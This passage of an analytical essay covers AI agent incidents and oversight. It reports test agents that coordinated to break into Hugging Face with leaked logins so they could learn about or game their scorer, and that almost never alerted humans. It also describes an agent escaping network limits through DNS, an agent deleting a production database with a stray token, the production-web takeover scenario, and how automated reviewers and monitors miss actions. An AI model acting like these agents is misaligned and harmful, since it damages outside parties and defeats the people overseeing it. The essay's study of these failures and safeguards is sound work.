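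A group of people would probably have tested this belief by having one person submit a flag and tell the others what happened. An agent stops running once it submits, so it couldn't report back in the ordinary way. The agents tried to learn about the scorer by other means, but they never found out that their main assumption was wrong.

Some agents soon began directing others. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. The new agent decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging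 Face and divided it into separate jobs.

Coordinators also recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks. They looked for agents that had little time left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment for two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have given in. According to Wijk and colleagues, this willingness to fail for the group let the agents reach results that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone.

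The agents also made rules that let any of them ask others to wait or veto a plan. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In a different case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. The veto could stop a particular action, but the agents that held it were pursuing the same cheating project.

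### Why agents joined the attack

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took private data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

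Wijk and colleagues used a model to look for the reasons in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Logins or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
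| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The rush looks like herding, but the figures are not conclusive. The agents had just learned that the break-in worked, and that alone could have convinced an agent that joining was worthwhile. Only a quarter cited an assignment. However, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and some treated the others' conduct as a justification. One noted that the attack was outside its task and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

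Agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. The investigators found strong evidence of this in a sample of 10 to 30 records, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The agents' doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen login.

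The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, and according to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's investigators also believed that the intruders wanted benchmark answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This was the chief motive for roughly 60% of the 100 agents, compared with about 30% for finding solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives were often hard to separate. The motive affects the remedy, because securing the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how they will be scored. Telling them how the scorer works might have removed most of the reason for the attack.

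### How many agents considered telling a person

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their about 1,300 records for agents that thought about alerting a person to the hacking, the cheating or other unwanted activity. They found between three and six, and none of these agents alerted anyone.

An AI model did the searching and may have missed some cases, but the count would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Even six agents would be less than half a percent. One agent considered reporting some exposed login details but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

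If 1,200 human contractors had received the same tasks, one phone call to a manager would have exposed the scheme. The agents had no obvious way to report it, and the investigators found that the agents did not look for one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident. An agent that can report a task as impossible without penalty has less reason to cheat. It is less clear whether it would also report other agents, because some of the agents that considered doing so thought it was none of their business.

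### What outsiders could check

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, which excluded OpenAI's own response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff saw in May, why the June run continued and what leaders knew in July. Hugging Face's disclosures support the dates of the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the earlier decisions.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that, while drafting, they were aware that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

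A larger weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the analysis was "very credulous" and tended to accept the attackers' own reasoning. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the records. The alterations the investigators found were obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

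These problems make the findings about the agents' motives less certain than the counts of agents and messages, because a credulous model had to interpret the motives, while the counts come from the board itself. The investigators also tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors, and concluded that they had the records of the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

The incident also happened in an internal test, where OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI argues that its customers' agents are much safer. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Its automated reviewer, which customers can switch on, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

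Both claims are plausible, but they are OpenAI's own, and it tested them on an incident it already understood. If it applied evenly, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents misbehaving, and a single agent found the login details that hundreds of others went on to use. But seven agents might never have found one another, and then the harm would have fallen more than a hundredfold. The experiments, as OpenAI describes them, measured how often agents misbehave, so they do not show what the remaining ones would do as a group.

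### OpenAI's remedies

By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model altogether. Four days later it found one more version from the same family still in use, which shows that a company has to know everywhere a model is running before it can stop it.

OpenAI then announced tighter limits on network access, stronger barriers between agents and the systems around them, and more training against cheating and unauthorised communication. It is also building a way to halt every test of a given kind at once, and writing down who may pause work and when.

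OpenAI now uses models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, which it had previously done mostly for its internal coding agents. It aims for alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is the most direct response to the mistake of 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board but advised that the run need not stop.

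If the monitor is often wrong, staff will feel pressure to declare alarms false, since each pause under the rule can interrupt a large training run. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so the outcome would have depended on whether they obeyed the new rule.

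### The September escape and the pause

The first serious test came within a month, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that OpenAI then paused all work in which its most capable models used tools.

In a complaint filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this claim. If it is correct, detection time had fallen from eight days to a few minutes, and almost all of the remaining delay came from deciding what to do and acting on it. The two hours were also four times the half hour that OpenAI had given its staff to rule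 out a false alarm.

OpenAI spent the 11-day pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of the strengthened environment, whereas in July it had closed the known gap and resumed the next day. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found unknown flaws and wrong settings, which let them escape, reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the flaws and settings and resumed training on 1 October.

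This is a better repair because OpenAI looked for routes that no agent had yet used in earnest. OpenAI says only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. Finding more gaps also doesn't make agents less inclined to use them.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. The finding weakens OpenAI's argument that those safeguards would have caught the July attack, because a monitor can flag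 only the actions it receives.

The July attack was not an isolated case. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 were not necessarily successful attacks. The two counts may also use different definitions, but if they use the same one, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of the incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress who supports mandatory reporting, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not know for sure, because companies still chose which incidents to report.

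## What happens when agents deal mainly with other agents

The attack on Hugging Face became known because people there found intruders in their systems and said so publicly. Investigators found no agent that had reported it. Companies also rely on outsiders to correct much smaller mistakes every day. If the tool-hire company sends a builder a broken drill, he complains. If it orders 300 generators instead of 30, the manufacturer's sales clerk may hold the order until somebody confirms it. If such mistakes continue, customers and suppliers leave, and the company has to change or close.

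In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit". People who complain or leave correct a company even though they have no duty to supervise it and know nothing about its software. They act on their own needs, such as the builder's need to drill holes.

Now suppose the manufacturer sells through an agent. The order for 300 generators arrives in the right format from a customer that has always paid, so the agent accepts it. The delivery firm's agent books ten lorries, and the insurer's agent raises the premium. Each agent follows its instructions, and there is no clerk to notice that the order is unusually large.

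Suppose five parties handle the order, and the person at each has a 30% chance of questioning it. The chance that at least one of them will question it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If agents replace four of the five people and each agent has a 2% chance of questioning the order, the overall chance falls to 35%, and most of that comes from the one remaining person. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would vary a lot between trades.

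Agents can object too, and they can leave more easily than people. A purchasing agent could compare fifty suppliers every night, which no human buyer would do, so agents may put more pressure on suppliers to correct high prices and late deliveries. But an agent leaves only for reasons that its instructions or training give it. A human buyer might also drop a supplier whose drivers look exhausted. If nobody thought to mention drivers to the agent, the supplier can overwork them without losing the agent's business.

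A chain of agents usually still ends with a person, such as the builder with the broken drill. This kind of correction would disappear altogether only if companies stopped needing that person as well.

### One or many people, one or many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort the ways people delegate work to AI by how many people and AI systems are involved. An institution with a single goal can also count as a person.

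| Type (people/systems) | At the tool-hire company | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | The owner and the database agent | The agent doesn't do what the owner wants |
| Single/multi | The owner and three agents | The agents work badly together, as when a misread email leads to refunds |
| Multi/single | Two owners who share one agent | The owners want different things |
| Multi/multi | The company, its suppliers and its customers, each with their own agents | The agents together cause harm that nobody asked for |

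For each type, the report covers whether people can understand, instruct and keep control of the systems. Most alignment work, which aims to get AI systems to do what people want, concerns the first row.

Solving the problem in the first row of the table would not solve the one in the last. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch compares the problem to pollution. Someone who drives to work gets there on time, but the exhaust harms almost only other people.

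Agents can leave all their owners worse off even when each agent serves its own owner perfectly. Suppose 100 tool-hire companies buy generators from one manufacturer, and their agents learn to reserve more than they need because cancelling is free. Each company gains security worth £10 a day, but its extra reservations cause delays that cost every company, itself included, 20p a day. A single company is therefore £9.80 a day better off if its agent over-reserves. If all 100 agents do it, each company gains £10 a day and loses £20. Every owner could inspect their own agent and find nothing to correct, because that agent's extra reservations do benefit its owner.

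People also disagree about what the systems should do. Critch says some people would accept a 1% risk of dying to double their lifespan and others would not, so "aligned with human values" has no clear meaning when many people are involved. No one is responsible for the result either, even if everyone wants a good one. Critch describes a patient who gets a large bill because the insurer, the doctor's office and the patient could each have checked the insurance coverage, but none did.

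Critch therefore expects companies to neglect the last row. He thinks commercial incentives will solve much of the single/single problem, because customers pay for a system that does what they want, but no customer pays to prevent conflict between other people's systems. His point about conflict is persuasive. His expectation about the single/single problem was easier to accept in 2020 than it is after the summer of 2026, when one of the richest AI companies could not keep its own agents on their task.

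### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines what could happen when many companies delegate work to AI systems. Software firms begin to sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

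In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another because they can make deals faster that way. Together, these companies can make almost anything without outside help, and Critch calls the group the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of the staff, who leave with generous payments.

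People do well at first because goods become very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

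The ordinary ways of correcting a company fail in turn. While everything is cheap, consumers have little to complain about, and a court that looks for harm to them finds none. Later, consumers need the goods and can't refuse to buy them. Even if some did stop buying, it would have no effect once the companies earn their income from each other.

In the interview, Critch describes a robot that sells solar panels door to door. It could change the world's energy supply, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door, because it needs them as customers. A boycott like this would eventually fail against the companies in the production web, which stop needing human customers.

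Critch uses the story to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, a pattern that persists whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

He then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their business, and countries with strict rules relax them because companies are moving to countries with loose ones. In the fastest version, trading programs that run independently of any company begin to cover the Earth with factories in the second year.

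Competition keeps the process going. A company that slows down to consult people loses business to faster ones, and the economy returns to its course. Correcting one company's agent therefore achieves little, because a competitor takes over its customers. Critch suggests that it may be easier to change the conditions for everyone, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

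The retellings explain the idea well, but they are weak evidence for it. They all end the same way because Critch wrote them to, and the outcome in a real economy might depend much more on who automates what, and when.

### What the story assumes

The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Competition favours speed, so companies that let software decide will beat companies that wait for people.
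2. Automated companies come to trade mainly with other automated companies and stop depending on people as staff, suppliers or customers.
3. No single actor can stop the process, because a company that slows down loses business and a country that imposes strict rules loses companies.
4. The companies' activities drift away from what people need.

Critch supports the fourth premise by pointing out that many changes to conditions on Earth would kill people without harming machines. The companies could cause such changes without being hostile, if they had no reason to preserve the conditions people need.

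The first premise is clearly true of some markets. In the flash crash, programs traded faster than any person could follow, and a firm that had insisted on human approval would have made no trades. The premise is less obvious for tool hire, where a builder who needs a digger on Thursday hardly cares whether the answer takes three seconds or three minutes. A reviewer of Critch's post objected more broadly that the story depends on companies always making the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

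The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a group can often stop what no member can stop alone. If the 100 tool-hire companies agree to charge a small fee for cancelled reservations, the excess reservations end. The conclusion therefore also requires that companies and governments fail to reach such agreements, even when they can foresee the outcome.

### A simulated market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. One set-up had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, then searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, compared offers and paid one of the restaurants. Because the researchers had invented the customers and businesses, they could calculate how good each purchase was for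 the customer.

The best models made nearly the best possible purchases, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to take the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

Nobody had told the agents to value speed, and the customers gained nothing from it. Competition could therefore favour fast, automated sellers even in trades where people wouldn't mind waiting. The result also gives less reason to expect that purchasing agents will correct bad suppliers by leaving them, since an agent that accepts the first offer hardly compares suppliers. Some of the business agents tried to manipulate customers, for example with false claims about awards or instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Some models resisted, but others, including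 GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulators under the strongest attacks.

A company could probably fix the preference for first offers easily by making its agent wait for several offers before reading any of them. The experiment also used models from 2025. More importantly, the simulated businesses could not invest, go bankrupt or replace their staff, and no government regulated them. The experiment therefore gives some support to the premise about speed, but it provides almost no evidence about whether automated companies would stop needing people, or whether anyone could control those companies if they did.

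### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post that the story depends on systems that don't serve their owners. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. If the software that runs a company really works for the shareholders, it should eventually give them the profits. He asked when an aligned company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, and could not find that point in the story.

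He also asked why an aligned chief executive, human or not, wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. The outcome is a disaster for every company's owners, so their systems should predict it, warn them and look for a way for everyone to avoid it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people with loyal systems could have them work out how to cooperate.

Christiano thinks that looking after people would cost too little to decide the competition. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, and a group that spends more on human welfare reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimates, the group's share of it will have fallen by about half. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the group keeps

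10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original share, a fall of about 31%. But the result is sensitive to the cost. A group that reinvested only 50% would keep about 1% of its original share.

Carl Shulman, also commenting, applied the reply to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies and fight wars for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers told them that everyone was about to die, these few governments could agree to slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman accepted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers acted.

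These replies apply only to loyal systems, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't refute them, but those agents do show that systems can be disloyal. A warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. Knight Capital and OpenAI both had early warnings, but nobody stopped the system in time. In the production web, the warnings would presumably be much clearer, but the recipients would also have much more to lose by acting on them.

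Loyal systems may also be bad at seeing the danger. One commenter imagined two countries whose military AI systems sincerely recommend threats that lead to a war neither side wants. The countries' leaders trust this advice because the systems have been right about much else. Shulman doubted that people would hand such decisions to systems that forecast so badly.

### Whether companies can afford to ask

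Critch replies to Christiano that the owners themselves would give up the conversations. At first, the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects it. Then the board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so it tells the system to hold fewer of them. The system warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to keep their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

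Critch considers this system highly aligned because it did what the board asked and was honest about the consequences. For Christiano, a system that satisfies its owners with each decision while moving away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. They therefore disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Small departures from alignment could compound in the same way if nothing corrects them.

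The rest of the disagreement is about how much a company loses by keeping its AI systems answerable to people. Christiano believes it loses little, because an aligned system can act quickly on its owners' behalf and still return control when they ask. Critch believes that explaining, asking and waiting slow a company down enough for less careful rivals to overtake it, unless the companies reach an agreement. If Christiano is right about this, the third premise hardly matters, because nobody needs to stop a process that leaves the owners in charge.

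The reviewer with 12 agents and a growing queue shows why human oversight could cause long delays. But Christiano's reply doesn't require humans to approve every action. A board that meets with an honest system for an hour a month loses little time, provided it can understand the system's explanation. Understanding the explanation becomes harder as the system does more in a month, and nobody has measured how much harder.

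In 2021, Critch's personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance of a race that ends in unintended human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for other researchers, thought the race scenario was plausible only if people cannot make systems that serve them well and companies and countries cannot agree to limit the race. He guessed that technical researchers would achieve more by working on the first problem.

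### Selection pressure and gradual disempowerment

Later work describes parts of the same process without depending on one story. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky, including selection pressure. Developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the others, so traits that help an agent win can spread even if nobody wanted them. In the Microsoft market, for example, sellers that answered instantly with a mediocre offer would do well, giving other businesses a reason to copy them.

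Another factor on the list is destabilising dynamics, in which agents react to one another's reactions and small changes grow into large ones. The flash crash was over within the hour, and people could see that something was wrong, whereas the selection pressure in the production web can work for years while each change looks like an improvement. A pause in trading helps with a crash but not with selection pressure, because the same companies compete on the same terms when trading resumes.

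In *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose influence that didn't come from the law and that the law may not protect. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone.

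This challenges a part of Christiano's reply that the comments barely touched. He relies on shareholders' right to the profits, which courts and governments enforce. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to side with shareholders in a conflict with those companies. Christiano could answer that loyal systems would warn people about this too, while people still had the votes and property to prevent it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to make the next one harder to resist, so a late warning would help much less than an early one.

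The argument is about a future economy, and today's companies still depend heavily on people. The tool-hire company could replace its clerks, buyers and accountant with agents, and its suppliers could do the same, but its income would still come from builders who need working drills. The builders could complain about the drills or hire them elsewhere, though they couldn't see most of what the agents had agreed among themselves.

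## Automatic checks, limits and stops in place of human review

When agents replace the clerks who used to question odd orders, companies need another way to catch mistakes. They can have a model review each action, put one agent in charge of others, or set fixed limits such as a maximum refund. They also need ways to stop an agent and repair any harm it has already done.

### What Claude Code's automated reviewer checks

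Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated reviewer that now replaces approval prompts in most sessions. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without the reviewer's approval. Those edits are exempt because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer judges all other actions, including most commands, web requests, changes outside the project and attempts to start further agents.

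For each action, the reviewer receives the user's messages and a list of what the agent has done. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. The reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions when this material was included.

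The reviewer then has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because that job may belong to somebody else. It should also block an agent that gets a login error and starts looking for other credentials. Anthropic has since added actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want to take one of these actions have to do it themselves or switch the reviewer off.

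When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person decides what to do next. If nobody is connected, the program ends.

Work that one agent delegates to another needs an extra check. If the owner of the tool-hire company asks for a tidier database, the main agent might tell a second agent to delete 412 records. The second agent receives this order where a user's message would normally appear, so the deletion looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the order before the main agent sends it, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the owner wrote. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer reads everything it did but can only attach a warning to the result, and by then any deletion that got past the earlier checks has happened.

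### How often the reviewer is wrong

The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic tested both checks on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real ones) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
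| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The quick check alone would block about one harmless action in twelve. The slower stage removes about 95% of these wrong blocks, so only 0.4% of harmless actions are still blocked, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. At the 0.4% rate, a session needs about 5,000 harmless actions before wrong blocks alone reach the limit of 20.

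With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It calls the reviewer a big improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

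### Why a better average does not show independence

In the comparison with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But the comparison used planted commands that were clearly dangerous, and an agent's own mistakes may look quite different.

Suppose a test contains 900 blatant commands and 100 that follow from a plausible misreading of a vague request. A reviewer that blocks 98% of the blatant commands and 10% of the misreadings blocks 89% overall. If a capable agent almost never proposes a blatant command by itself, nearly all its mistakes come from misreadings, and the same reviewer will catch only about a tenth of them.

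These numbers are invented, and the real gap is evidently smaller, since the reviewer caught 83% of the 52 real cases. But there is reason to expect some gap, because the reviewer Anthropic describes runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agents it checks are usually Claude models too. If an agent reads "clean up" as permission to delete, a reviewer with similar training may read it the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from passing on its error directly, but doesn't remove errors that both models learned separately.

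A company could measure this by collecting every harmful change that users discovered later and counting how many the reviewer had approved. It could then compare that count with the count for a reviewer built on another developer's model. Both counts would still exclude harm that nobody ever discovers.

### An agent that managed another agent

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one agent supervised another for months. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts. For the second phase, the companies gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager. The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

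After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Discounts alone were a misleading measure of its success, because refunds and credits gave up the whole price of an item, while many discounts give up only part of it.

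Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They also missed the same things. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

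The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager and gives more credit to procedures. Before quoting a price, Claudius now had to look up what the item would cost and how long delivery would take. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic also never gave Claudius a way to pay, so a person had to approve every purchase. So many things changed during the second phase that nobody can say how much each one contributed.

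Other researchers expect more from agents that check one another. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of AI agents for medical imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) see promise in teams of agents with specialised roles, modelled on tumour boards, where hospital specialists discuss a patient's cancer. But they argue that adding agents can't make up for shallow reasoning or a lack of access to patient records, and they list cascade failures among the open problems.

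In the experiments described earlier, discussion among agents improved their answers, but access to evidence made the clearest difference. In the shop, too, the compulsory look-up seems to have helped more than the manager. A second agent probably adds most when it has to consult something the first one didn't. At the tool-hire company, an agent that checks refunds should therefore open the booking itself instead of relying on the payments agent's reasons.

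### Limits that need no judgement

A fixed limit can't repeat an agent's error of interpretation, because it doesn't interpret anything. If the tool-hire company's database allows only 20 records to be deleted an hour, it blocks the twenty-first deletion however convincing the reason for it.

| Limit | At the tool-hire company | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The payments agent may refund £500 a day | Harm that costs nothing, such as a deletion |
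| Rate cap | The database agent may delete 20 records an hour | One command that deletes the whole database |
| Narrow permissions | The email agent may suggest closures but not make them | Wrong suggestions that another agent accepts |
| Expiry time | The database agent's password stops working at 6 a.m. | Anything the agent does before then |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | An employee must confirm any deletion without a backup | Actions that nobody knew were irreversible |

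A rate cap gives people time to stop a mistake. Suppose the cap is 20 deletions an hour and the email agent wrongly closes 412 accounts at nine in the evening. By nine the next morning the database agent will have deleted 240 records, and an employee can save the other 172. But the cap also slows correct work, so a legitimate clean-up of the same size takes more than 20 hours.

Caps on individual agents can fail to limit the total when a company runs many agents. Ten agents that may each refund £500 a day can together refund £5,000 without any of them breaking its limit. The company also needs a cap on the total, enforced by something with access to all ten accounts.

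Reserving human approval for irreversible actions makes better use of reviewers' attention. In the earlier example, 12 agents sent one reviewer 60 requests an hour, and the reviewer could not keep up. If only one request in 20 concerns something irreversible, the reviewer receives three an hour and has time to read each one. The hard part is deciding beforehand which actions to treat as irreversible.

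### Which limits would have mattered at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a good test of these limits, though the first account of it was incomplete. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. He wrote that the agent hit a login problem in the trial copy of the system and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web addresses, but it also worked for deleting live data. Crane wrote that the backups were gone too, and that the newest copy he could use was three months old.

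In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider. He agrees that the deletion took effect immediately, with no undo option. But he says that Railway has recovered all the data, that it keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane also says the data is back. The loss, which Crane's post had described as permanent, was therefore temporary, but his customers, mostly car rental firms, had to work through a Saturday without three months of bookings.

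Crane also says that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens, but Abdelwahab says that customers could restrict them to one project, or to one environment within it, such as the trial copy. He concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to choose when creating a token. Both may be partly right, because Crane also wanted tokens restricted by type of action. A token that worked only in the trial copy would have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing the live site's addresses has to work on the live site, and without limits on the type of action, it might still have allowed the data there to be deleted.

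| Limit | Situation at PocketOS | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction against destructive actions | In place, according to Crane | None, since the agent deleted the volume anyway |
| Spending or rate cap | No rate cap on deletions, according to Crane | None, because one free request was enough |
| Token restricted to the trial copy | Available, according to Railway, but not used | Would have prevented the deletion |
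| Token that expires quickly | Not used | Would have helped only if the token had already expired |
| Confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Missing | Would have let a person refuse |
| Delay of 48 hours before a deletion becomes final | On Railway's website, but not for requests sent by software | Would have let Crane undo the deletion |

The delay would have been the most dependable of these, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake or react within nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, when almost two days of the delay would have remained. Railway now applies the delay to requests from software as well. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treats Railway's post as a partial admission of blame.

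The gap also shows why it's hard to list irreversible actions. An engineer who had deleted volumes on Railway's website would have known that those deletions could be undone, and would have wrongly assumed the same when software requested the deletion.

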